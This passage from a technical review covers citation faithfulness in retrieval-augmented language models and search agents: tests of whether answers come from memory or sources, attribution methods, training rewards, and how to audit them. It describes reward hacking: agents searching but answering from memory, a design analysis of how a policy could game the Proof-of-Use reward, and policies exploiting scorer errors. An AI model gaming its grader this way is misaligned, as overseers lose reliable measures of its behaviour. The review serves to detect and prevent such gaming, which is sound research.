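Planting lowered the rate by 16 points from the control, to 84.1%, presumably because the edit changed some answers enough to remove a citation that was already there. Without the control, 84.1% would look like widespread post-rationalization. For passages swapped in from another question, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control, which was only 0.2% across all models and datasets.

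In the main test, which used a retrieved but uncited passage, the base model's rates were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI (questions with many answers), 14.8% on HAGRID (information-seeking questions) and 2.9% on RAGTruth. RAGTruth's passages came from the web, while the others came from Wikipedia. RAGTruth answers were also longer, and Khan and Bhuyan can't say which difference explains the low rate.

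A control of exactly 0 shows that the same prompt produces the same answer, but not that planting four unrelated words would leave the citation unchanged. If an uncited passage also supports the claim, a small disturbance could be enough to move the citation. This could easily happen on Natural Questions, where all five passages came from a single document for 37% of the questions. Planting four words from an unrelated claim would be a better control. The results for swapped-in passages are somewhat reassuring, since a passage about another question is unlikely to support the claim. Those rates were lower, at 10.8%, 4.4%, 7.6% and 2.1%, but still far above their control.

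### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. All three were trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using RLVR, with rewards for correct final answers. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none of the rewards depended on citations. The table shows how often each model's citation moved to the altered passage in the main test.

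| Dataset | Base model (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent was significantly better than the base model on any dataset. R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). It also had higher rates on the other three datasets, but those differences could be due to chance. When the planted words went into a swapped-in passage, the RAGTruth difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

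The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. That is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID, so the study could have missed a smaller improvement. The confidence intervals are consistent with an improvement of up to about 7 points on Natural Questions, 5 on QAMPARI and HAGRID, and less than 1 on RAGTruth.

The agents also worked in an unfamiliar setting. They had learned to search over several turns and answer in their own format, but Khan and Bhuyan turned off search and gave every model the same five passages, so that differences in retrieval couldn't affect the citations. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The results may not hold when the agents choose their own sources. They are also weak evidence about agents such as DR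 Tulu, whose reward includes a citation score.

### What a moved citation means

A citation that moves to the altered passage doesn't by itself show post-rationalization, because that passage now contains words from the claim. The prompt tells the model to use only the numbered passages and to put exactly one citation on each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan accept that citing the altered passage could count as obeying the prompt, and they didn't check by hand how often this interpretation applies.

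It fits the Heath Ledger case poorly. An unfinished phrase at the end of a cartoon summary doesn't establish who played the Joker in the film, and the model had another passage that did. It would fit better in cases where the four words complete a fact that the passage partly states.

Planting the same words in a sentence that denies the claim, or scrambling their order, can distinguish a model that cites whatever supports its claim from one that matches words. The first should leave the citation where it was, while the second may still move it.

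Even this wouldn't show where the answer came from. To find out, we could put one invented name in the article about Ledger and a different one in the planted words. An answer with the article's name would have come from the article, one with the planted name from the altered passage, and "Heath Ledger" from memory. If the model gave the article's name but cited the cartoon summary, the citation would be unfaithful whatever the prompt allowed.

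The probe also misses careful post-rationalization. A model that answers from memory and then picks the best supporting passage would ignore four planted words and get a perfect result. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a policy during training when its citations follow planted words. That might teach the policy to match citations more carefully without making it rely more on the passages.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives some support to the word-matching interpretation. Van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. Activations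 at the answer were not among those that had the largest effects.

Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model they studied may decide to cite in parallel with producing its answer, rather than because it took the answer from the document. They didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. They also studied only one model, mostly with one document at a time, where the choice is whether to cite, not which passage.

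### Changing the facts in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether an answer came from memory. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. For example, the edited passages gave 1866 as the year the Seljuk Empire began, but the model still wrote 1037 and cited two of those passages.

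By this test, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims from each of six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters came from memory. The four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters added citations to 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as they did to claims from the passages.

The rates depend on how believable the false number is. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably behaving well, so the smallest change gives the most useful estimate. An earlier version of the test gave 18.7% instead of 8.2% because it left the original number in passage titles, where the model could still read it.

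This test can also miss reliance on memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of 425 claims, but it still followed the edited passages on 191 of them. The original passages agreed with the model's memory, and the test doesn't show which of the two the model relied on when given those passages. An audit could use this test alongside the planting probe, which detects careless citation even when the answer came from the passages.

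Abbas and colleagues also tried to use four NLI classifiers to identify claims that the models had made from memory. The results ranged from 0.415 to 0.650 across the six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The classifiers had missed a single wrong detail, as support scorers often do. The edits had removed the original number from every passage, and for Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory had its number in the cited passage, so an accurate support scorer should have rejected them all. The missing numbers also rule out the paper's explanation, which is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. Even a perfect scorer couldn't detect post-rationalization with the original passages, because there the cited source does support the claim.

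### Removing sources and measuring the change

Other measures of use remove part of the context and check whether the model becomes less likely to write the same response. The simplest is leave-one-out. For a response R to a question Q with context C, the score of source j is

leave-one-out(j) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without source j, Q)

If removing passage 1 lowers the probability of "Berlin" from 0.9 to 0.3, passage 1 scores log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9 because the model learned the capital in training, the score is 0. The score is also 0 if a second passage names Berlin, because either passage is enough on its own.

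Leave-one-out requires a separate run of the model for every source, which is expensive when each sentence counts as a source. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the scores more cheaply. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead remove random sets of sources and fit a simple model to the results. Let vⱼ be 1 if source j stays and 0 if it goes, and let f(v) be the probability of the original response with the remaining sources. ContextCite fits

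log(f(v) ÷ (1 − f(v))) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d·v_d

and uses each weight wⱼ as the score of source j. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter for any one statement. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries. With 32 removals, it generally identified influential sources at least as well as attention weights, gradients, text similarity or leave-one-out. They also tested it on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document by an attacker to control the model's response. In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source 90 times. This is good evidence that the scores can track causal influence, although an injected instruction is an unusually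 easy cause to find. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that needs even less computation because it learns to use the model's attention weights to predict the effects of removing sources.

A low context attribution score can mean either that a source is irrelevant or that the model already has the same information in its weights, as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) points out. The paper compares how four methods ranked sources before and after fine-tuning put some of the information into the weights. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

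Abbas and colleagues found that removal scores were poor at distinguishing claims based on the passages from those made from memory. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across their six models, and ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, which is about chance. Removing a passage shows whether the model needed it to produce the claim, but not whether the model relied on it when memory could also have supplied the answer.

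### Training on the effect of removal

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used removal scores to train a model to choose better citations. For a statement r with cited sentences E from the context C, they define a necessity score and a sufficiency score:

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The reward is their sum, in which log p(r | C) cancels:

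reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 0.6 with the full context, 0.1 without the cited sentences and 0.5 with only the cited sentences. Necessity is log(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, and sufficiency is log(0.5/0.6), or −0.18. The reward is their sum, 1.61. The calculation doesn't need human labels or a separate judge.

Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could already cite individual sentences. They kept each statement fixed, sampled ten possible citations for it and chose the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer answers with the chosen citations over its original answers. The results on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, were as follows.

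| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training on the chosen citations | 77.9 |
| Training, then choosing the best of ten | 79.1 |

A model can easily raise the reward by citing more. If it cited the whole context, necessity would compare the full context with none, and sufficiency would be 0. Chuang and colleagues therefore limited the length of the citations they could choose. They also added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations when these were shorter, so that length alone wouldn't identify the preferred answer. Without this balancing, citations averaged 152.9 tokens, compared with 105.7 with it, and citation precision on one set of questions was 62.9, down from 77.9 before training. Even with balancing, average citation length rose to 195.2 tokens when the model was trained on four times as much data,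 and citation F1 on the same questions fell from 71.5 to 64.4.

The reward comes closer to measuring use than a support score does, but the benchmark doesn't test whether use improved, because GPT-4o judged only whether the cited text supported each statement. Sentences that influence a statement often support it too, so we would expect better support if the method worked, but that isn't direct evidence that the citations show where the answers came from. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, necessity and sufficiency scores only weakly distinguished claims made from memory, averaging 0.594 and 0.674.

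If the model writes a statement entirely from memory, removing any set of source sentences leaves the statement's probability about the same. Every possible citation then gets a reward near 0, as does citing nothing, which gives the model no reason to drop a misleading citation. Because the preferred and rejected answers contain the same statements, the training also doesn't directly reward the model for relying more on its sources. Other researchers have tried to reward that reliance in search agents by altering the evidence the agents retrieve.

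## Rewarding dependence on the retrieved evidence

A search agent leaves a record of queries, documents and reasoning that can look like research even when the answer came from memory. Most training rewards can't tell the difference, because they combine a score for correct format with a score for a correct final answer:

reward = λ · format + (1 − λ) · answer correctness

An agent that already knows the capital of Germany can run a search, ignore the results, answer "Berlin" and earn the full reward. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. The agent earns high rewards for well-formed tool calls and correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't causally depend on what the tools return. They describe two signs of this, which are that the agent uses the same tool whatever the question, or that its reasoning and answers stay the same when the meaning of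 the returned text changes. Only the unchanged answers are direct evidence that the agent ignores its sources, because an agent that always uses web search may still rely on every result.

### The Proof-of-Use reward

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use web search, a web browser, a local document collection and a knowledge graph. Every result has an identifier. From the second step on, the agent must begin each step by stating whether the latest results helped, yes or no, and citing the ones that did. A step earns +1 if the format is correct, the cited identifiers exist, and a "yes" has citations while a "no" has none, and −1 otherwise. The citation score is the average over these steps.

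A perturbation term then tests whether the verdict depends on the content of the results. The program picks one correctly formatted step at random and alters its results. Let q be the probability of "yes" with the real results and q′ the probability after the change. If the agent said yes, the program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic, and the reward is q − q′. If the agent said no, the program replaces one result with a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant, which may be false, and the reward is q′ − q. An agent that said yes and whose probability of "yes" drops from 0.9 to 0.2 after the replacement receives 0.7, while one that says yes to everything receives about 0.

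The final answer receives a score for support and a score for correctness. For support, a judge model checks the answer against the cited evidence, using the faithfulness metric from the evaluation library Ragas. The answer score is

α · support + (1 − α) · correctness, with α = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(κ(c − τ)))

where c is a running average of the policy's correctness, τ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply the weight shifts. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, for example, support has a weight of 0.88 when the policy gets 30% of questions right and 0.12 when it gets 70% right. Ma and colleagues wanted support to guide the policy early in training, when correct answers are rare. The full reward is the average of the citation, perturbation and answer scores, or −1 if the overall format is wrong.

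### What the results measure

The table shows results on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy is the share of answers that a judge model graded as correct, and F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer. DeepResearcher is an agent trained with ordinary format and answer rewards.

| Agent | HotpotQA, judged | HotpotQA, F1 | 2Wiki, judged | 2Wiki, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
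| Search-R1 (base) | 63.0 | 55.9 | 47.9 | 44.6 |
| DeepResearcher, web tools only | 64.3 | 52.8 | 66.6 | 59.7 |
| DeepResearcher+, same tools as Proof-of-Use | 61.7 | 50.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| Proof-of-Use, imitation only | 45.5 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 37.6 |
| Proof-of-Use | 67.2 | 54.9 | 78.0 | 68.3 |

Proof-of-Use beat DeepResearcher+ in judged accuracy by 5.5 points on HotpotQA and 10.6 on 2Wiki. With 512 questions per dataset, the HotpotQA difference is only about two standard errors, but the 2Wiki difference is much clearer. On five datasets not used in training, Proof-of-Use had the highest judged accuracy on all five and the highest F1 on three.

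These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the Proof-of-Use agent had learned to imitate GPT-5 sessions in the required format. Ma and colleagues report its performance after imitation alone, but not after the same imitation followed by reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards.

In their ablations, which compare training curves, altering the evidence at two steps per attempt instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result. Weighting support and correctness equally throughout training slowed learning and lowered final performance. Removing the support score made training unstable and often caused it to collapse. They don't discuss what happened without the perturbation term, the part of the reward that tests for dependence on the evidence.

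Ma and colleagues also offer little direct evidence that the trained agent depends on its sources. In one example, they replaced a tool's results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the results as unhelpful and tried another tool. They say this pattern was consistent, but they don't report how often it occurred. The test is also close to what the agent practised in training. An agent that passes it could still answer from memory when the results look relevant.

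The other behavioural results concern tool choice. DeepResearcher+ made 94.6% of its calls to web search, while Proof-of-Use used its tools more evenly. On a set of biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8 and Proof-of-Use's from 45.6 to 43.9. These results are evidence that Proof-of-Use selects tools better, but they don't show where its answers came from.

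### How a policy could game Proof-of-Use

Ma and colleagues don't report that any policy gamed their reward. The weaknesses below are an analysis of its design, not experimental findings.

The perturbation term could reward a policy for recognising topics. In the Germany example, a policy that accepts any passage about Berlin would accept the one about night-life. When the program replaces that passage with text about volcanoes, the verdict changes and the policy earns nearly the full reward, although the original passage never answered the question. The same policy does well in the opposite case, because the inserted passage is on topic. That case also rewards the policy for accepting a plausible passage, even one that falsely says the capital has moved to Munich.

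A stricter test would keep the topic and change only the fact that matters, but harder substitutions may make training less effective. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards search steps by comparing the retrieved documents with substitutes. Average accuracy was 43.0% with random documents, 41.4% with the lowest-ranked results for the same query, and 40.3% with the documents removed. These differences are small and measure only accuracy, so we can't tell from them which substitution best teaches a model to use evidence.

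A policy could also give evidence-sensitive verdicts and still answer from memory. After altering the evidence, the program measures only the new verdict and doesn't regenerate the reasoning or the answer. For the Germany question, a policy could cite passage 1, change its verdict when that passage is removed, and answer "Berlin" because it learned the capital in pretraining. If the probability of "yes" falls by 0.9, its reward is (1 + 0.9 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.97. A policy that took the answer from the passage would earn the same reward. To tell the two policies apart, the program would have to change the capital named in the passage and generate the answer again.

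The support score is another entailment-style proxy, so it can't detect when a model answers from memory either. Its weight also falls as correctness improves, so a policy that becomes accurate by relying on memory would face less pressure to support its answers.

### Scoring the reasoning that follows a search

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, reward changes in the reasoning itself. After each search, they calculate how likely the agent's next reasoning and query were with the results visible, and again with the model's attention to those results blocked. For a next step of m tokens, the score is

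(1/m) · [log p(next step | results visible) − log p(next step | results blocked)]

Without the division by m, the expected score is the KL divergence between the policy's output distributions with and without the results. So a policy can raise the score by reacting to anything in the results, whether or not it helps answer the question. This happens in Guo and colleagues' ablation. The middle columns give the share of attempts judged to rely on each kind of evidence, for the 7-billion-parameter model.

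| Reward | Supporting evidence (%) | Irrelevant evidence (%) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 21.9 | 11.3 | 37.2 |
| Dependence only | 48.5 | 28.9 | 43.0 |
| Both | 60.7 | 9.1 | 50.4 |

Rewarding dependence alone more than doubled reliance on both relevant and irrelevant evidence. Adding a reward for correct answers reversed the rise for irrelevant evidence, presumably because following it rarely leads to the right answer. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Its reliance on irrelevant evidence rose from 12.4% to 31.7% with the dependence reward alone, then fell to 10.6% when the correctness reward was added. The accuracy gain from rewarding dependence alone is less certain, because Guo and colleagues' plain GRPO baseline scored 42.9, almost the same as the dependence-only model.

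GPT-5.5 also classified whole attempts as driven mainly by evidence or by prior knowledge. It classified 70.2% of correct answers from the agent trained with the combined reward as driven by evidence, against 59.4% for an agent trained with a reward for steps that make the correct answer more likely. But this classification relied only on the written reasoning, so a policy that answers from memory and then describes the documents convincingly could also be counted as driven by evidence.

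### Testing dependence by changing the documents

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, tested dependence more directly. They took questions that agents had answered correctly after searching, replaced the correct answer in the retrieved documents with a different one, and had the agents answer again. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models in their version of Search-R1 kept their original answers in 4.9% and 4.6% of cases. The untrained models kept theirs in 6.9% and 6.1%. By this test, agents rewarded mainly for correct answers seldom ignore a document that contradicts their answer.

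However, Cheng and colleagues caution that a changed answer doesn't prove the agent reasoned from the evidence. The agent may have copied a name that appeared in the right place, or the edit may have confused it.

Their human audit found a larger problem with support. Annotators examined 180 correct answers from each 3-billion-parameter agent and found that the retrieved evidence did not support 17.2% of Search-R1's answers and 5.0% of Search-G1's. For an agent trained with GPT-5 as a judge of support, 8.3% were unsupported. On 600 questions given to both, Search-G1 produced correct, supported answers 36.0% of the time and the agent trained with the GPT-5 judge 35.5%, so rewarding support directly worked about as well on this measure as rewarding dependence.

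Search-G1's reward also allows for questions that don't need a search. If the model already knows an answer, paying it to depend on documents encourages pointless searching. The rewards for correct answers are

after searching: 1 + 0.6 · d · n, minus 0.02 for searching more than once

without searching: 1 + 0.5 · (1 − n)

where d estimates whether deleting the retrieved text would change the answer, and n estimates whether the model needs to search. Suppose d is 0.8. If n is 0.9, a correct answer earns 1.43 after one search and 1.05 without searching. If n is 0.1, these rewards are 1.05 and 1.45, so training favours answering directly.

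Small classifiers estimate d and n from the model's internal activations, which takes less compute than deleting the evidence and generating another answer every time. But they become less accurate as the policy changes. On 2Wiki, the 3-billion-parameter model's classifier for d scored 0.589 after 150 training updates, where 0.5 is chance. With regular retraining, it scored 0.878.

### VERITAS

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, propose three measures of faithfulness for search agents, along with a training method called VERITAS. Each measure compares neighbouring parts of the agent's record:

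- Think–search faithfulness asks whether a query follows from the reasoning before it. An NLI classifier from *TRUE* or a judge model decides.
- Information–think faithfulness asks whether the reasoning after a search reflects the results. A judge model decides.
- Think–answer faithfulness asks whether the last block of reasoning supports the answer. In practice, a program usually checks whether the answer's text appears there.

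Search-R1 scored 93.5% for think–search faithfulness on Natural Questions but only 68.5% for information–think faithfulness. A version trained with an extra reward for format was slightly more accurate but scored 24.1% for information–think faithfulness. This version often moved straight to another query without discussing the results, and tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns. Outcome and format rewards therefore don't ensure that an agent explains how it used its evidence. But an agent can use a document without writing about it, so a low score doesn't prove that the agent ignored the results.

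VERITAS adds small rewards for information–think and think–answer faithfulness to the usual reward for a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues left out think–search faithfulness because it was already high. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model to imitate Claude's information–think judgements, since calling Claude throughout training would have been slow and expensive.

The version that rewarded only information–think faithfulness and correct answers had the highest accuracy. The table shows averages over seven datasets. The run in the last row used the faithfulness reward from the start, while the usual schedule adds it after the first pass through the training data.

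| Training | Correct answers (%) | Information–think faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 60.8 |
| VERITAS, reward introduced later | 44.7 | 69.7 |
| VERITAS, reward from the start | 43.3 | 76.6 |

With the later reward, think–answer faithfulness also rose from 80.8% to 86.9%, although training didn't reward it. Information–think faithfulness improved unevenly, from 76.2% to 93.3% on Natural Questions but only from 34.9% to 35.4% on 2Wiki, where agents must combine several facts.

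Zhou and colleagues used the same reward model for training and for this evaluation, so the policy may partly have learned what that model accepts. The reward model had agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from Search-R1 before VERITAS training. The researchers say the policy hacked the reward when it was applied from the start. Accuracy stayed at about Search-R1's level while measured faithfulness rose, which could reflect hacking or an ordinary trade-off. Human ratings of the final models' reasoning would help show which explanation is right.

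Even accurate scores on all three measures wouldn't establish use, because an agent could summarise its results correctly and still answer from memory.

### Citation-aware rubric rewards

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, address a different shortcut, in which an agent answers a long question by solving only part of it. One of their questions leads from a charity through a hospital, a city and a bus depot to a highway, and asks who took over a scenic section of it in the early 1970s. An agent rewarded only for correct answers recognised the highway and correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. But in its reasoning it guessed that the city might be Ottawa, when it was Kingston, and cited nothing for the earlier steps.

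To reward the missing work, a language model first splits each question into statements that each cover one step, with placeholders for the unknown names. These statements form the rubric. A statement counts only if the final response names everything in it, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported statements connects it to the answer. The connection requirement stops an agent from earning credit for an unrelated city that also happens to have stone buildings. If r is the share of statements that count, a correct answer earns

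0.7 + 0.3 · r ÷ r_max

where r_max is the highest share among the attempts at that question. A wrong answer earns 0. Suppose two correct attempts satisfy two and eight of eight statements. They earn 0.775 and 1, so training favours the more thorough one. But if no attempt satisfies more than two, a correct attempt that satisfies two also earns 1. The reward can discourage a shortcut only if the policy sometimes does better.

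This rubric specifies what needs evidence, whereas the DR Tulu reward scores whatever claims the policy makes, so adding easy claims does not raise the reward here. The judge still pools all the cited pages, as DR Tulu's judge does for each claim. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 pages per response to stop agents from citing large numbers of them.

They compared the rubric reward with ordinary outcome training on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. These are the results for a 30-billion-parameter model. The statement counts come from questions that all three versions solved, which averaged 10.1 statements.

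| Training | Accuracy, 64,000 tokens (%) | Accuracy, 128,000 tokens (%) | Pages cited | Statements satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 | 20.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Correct answers | 16.0 | 18.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Correct answers and rubric | 17.9 | 24.8 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Outcome training improved accuracy at the 64,000-token limit used in training but reduced accuracy at twice that limit. The agent also made fewer tool calls as training continued, which fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that it had learned to stop checking early. The rubric reward reduced this tendency, but the agent still left about half of the statements unsatisfied.

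Removing the connection requirement from a 4-billion-parameter version lowered its BrowseComp accuracy from 17.5% to 15.1%. Zhang and colleagues report that, without the requirement, the agent learned to satisfy isolated statements with unrelated names. Giving rubric credit to wrong answers as well lowered accuracy to 13.3%, because some wrong answers then received positive advantages. In a manual check, the judge assessed 95.1% of the statements correctly, but the check covered only ten sessions, all from the imitation-trained model.

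The rubric measures whether the cited pages support each step, and an agent can collect such pages after settling on an answer. One session in the paper concerns a spy who accidentally blew their cover to a group of foreign officers. The rubric-trained agent noted that its source mentioned a former acquaintance rather than foreign officers, decided that it could cite the source anyway, and gave the correct final answer. Looking for evidence after making a guess is still useful if conflicting evidence would change the agent's answer. Zhang and colleagues didn't alter the pages to test this.

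## How to audit a faithfulness reward

When a faithfulness reward rises during training, the team needs to know how much of the rise comes from better-supported answers and whether the model relies more on its sources. The reward alone can't show either, so an audit needs measurements that aren't used in training, taken before, during and after the run.

### Before training

The cheapest check is to score texts whose correct ranking the team already knows. Ramprasad and Wallace used four kinds of edit that suit any support scorer:

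- Correct one unsupported detail and change nothing else. The score should rise. The GenAudit dataset contains such pairs for summaries of news, Reddit posts and clinical text.
- Reword a claim without changing its meaning. The score should barely move.
- Add a phrase that asserts nothing. The score shouldn't rise.
- Change a fact in the source. The score should follow the source, even where the source is now false.

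The team should run these tests through the whole reward, including the steps that split answers into claims, shorten long sources and average the results, because any of these steps can make the reward wrong even when the classifier is good. The tests miss weaknesses that nobody thought to look for. They also don't show whether the policy would ever write text that exploits the weaknesses they find.

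Selecting the best of many samples gives a better preview of training. For example, the team could sample 64 answers to each of 200 questions and keep the highest-scoring answer to each. Annotators then label these 200 answers and another 200 picked at random, without knowing which are which. If the selected answers have much higher scores but no better support, training on the score will probably also raise scores without improving support.

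This method also finds rare errors that a random sample would probably miss. If one in a thousand of the starting model's answers contains a top-scoring error, 64 samples per question should include such an answer for about 12 of the 200 questions, and the scorer will select it each time. Labelling the best of 4 and the best of 16 from the same samples shows whether support keeps rising as the scorer chooses from more answers.

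Even so, some errors are too rare to appear among 12,800 answers. Choosing the best of 64 answers produces a KL divergence from the starting model of at most about 3.2 (log n − (n − 1)/n, with n = 64), and a long training run can produce a larger divergence. Best-of-n sampling also misses strategies that a model learns only during training, such as working out what its grader rewards.

### During training

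At each checkpoint, the model should answer the same set of held-out questions. The team can then record the reward alongside:

- a second scorer that plays no part in training
- the number of words, claims, supported claims and citations per answer
- the share of copied text
- how often the model declines to answer

These figures help show how the policy is earning its reward. If the share of supported claims rises while their number falls, the policy is probably leaving things out. If the number of claims rises but people find the answers no more useful, the policy may be padding its answers. The team should calculate scores both with and without refusals, since that choice alone can change the result substantially.

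Two scorers will disagree even before training. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran five scorers on the same answers from scientific research agents. Depending on the scorer, about 3% to 18% of citations were marked as unsupported. The scorers mostly agreed about which citations were supported. But among the three that output continuous scores, agreement about which citations to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30, where 1 means they flagged the same ones.

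A change in the gap between two scorers is therefore more informative than the gap itself. If the training scorer's pass rate rises by 20 points and the other scorer's by 2, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training scorer's errors. Equal rises are weaker evidence that faithfulness improved, because scorers tend to share errors. A team that uses the second scorer to choose among many checkpoints is also optimising against it, and needs a different one for the final evaluation.

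Someone also has to read the answers. A team can take a few dozen whose verdict flipped during training and sort the changes into corrections, omissions, vaguer wording, copying and new errors, as Roit and colleagues did. This misses unsupported claims that passed at every checkpoint, so the team should also read some answers that never flipped, especially ones that the second scorer rejects.

### Why the scorer needs testing again after training

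Two rates describe how accurate a pass-or-fail scorer is. Sensitivity is the share of supported answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of unsupported answers that it rejects. If θ is the true share of supported answers, then

pass rate = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity)

Suppose that two-thirds of a model's answers are supported both before and after training, and that the scorer's sensitivity stays at 0.95. Suppose also that the model learns to make errors that the scorer accepts, so the scorer's specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.20.

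| Share of all answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and passed | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Unsupported and passed | 0.067 | 0.267 |
| Pass rate | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| True support rate | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The pass rate rises by 20 points although support hasn't improved at all.

Rearranging the equation gives a way to correct for the scorer's mistakes:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

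This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, using human labels to estimate their sensitivity and specificity.

In the example, the new specificity gives 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or 0.667, which is correct. The old specificity gives 0.70 ÷ 0.75, or 0.933. A team that tested its scorer only before training would therefore report a figure further from the truth than the raw pass rate.

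Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge can rank two models in the wrong order when it grades one more accurately than the other. In one test, a Mistral judge graded answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points. A team comparing a trained model with its starting model risks the same error, although these judges were grading correctness, not support.

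The results from Goo and colleagues support the same conclusion. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, their strictest scorer rejected 75% of supported claims and 97% of unsupported ones. At those rates, it should reject at least 75% of any large set of citations, whatever their quality. Yet none of the five scorers rejected more than about 18% of the agents' citations. Unless the strictest scorer used a different threshold for those citations, its accuracy on SciFact can't have carried over to the agents' answers.

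### When the correction is too unstable

Even with fresh labels, the formula works poorly once the scorer can barely tell supported answers from unsupported ones. Suppose people label 300 answers, of which 100 are unsupported. The standard error of the estimated specificity is then about 0.04. Before training, an error of that size in either direction keeps the corrected support rate between 65% and 68%. After training, the same error can put the rate anywhere between 55% and 74%, because the formula's denominator has shrunk from 0.75 to 0.15.

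For the lightly regularised 2023 summariser, the earlier estimate of false passes implies a specificity of at most 0.12, so the denominator would be at most 0.12 even if the scorer passed every supported summary. When the denominator is this small, it is better to rely mainly on the human labels.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a newer method that does this automatically. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, PPI combines a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. For a support rate, the refined version known as PPI++ is

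estimate = human support rate + λ · (pass rate on unlabelled answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

where the human support rate comes from the labelled answers. Suppose that people judge 65% of 300 answers supported, while the scorer passes 68% of those answers and 70% of another 10,000. The labelled sample seems to contain slightly worse answers than usual. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 66.6%.

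The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor scorer gets little weight. In the running example, the best λ is about 0.79 before training and 0.37 afterwards. With a very large unlabelled sample, the scorer makes 300 human labels as informative as about 740 before training, but only about 320 afterwards. The scorer may therefore save very little labelling in an audit of a heavily optimised policy.

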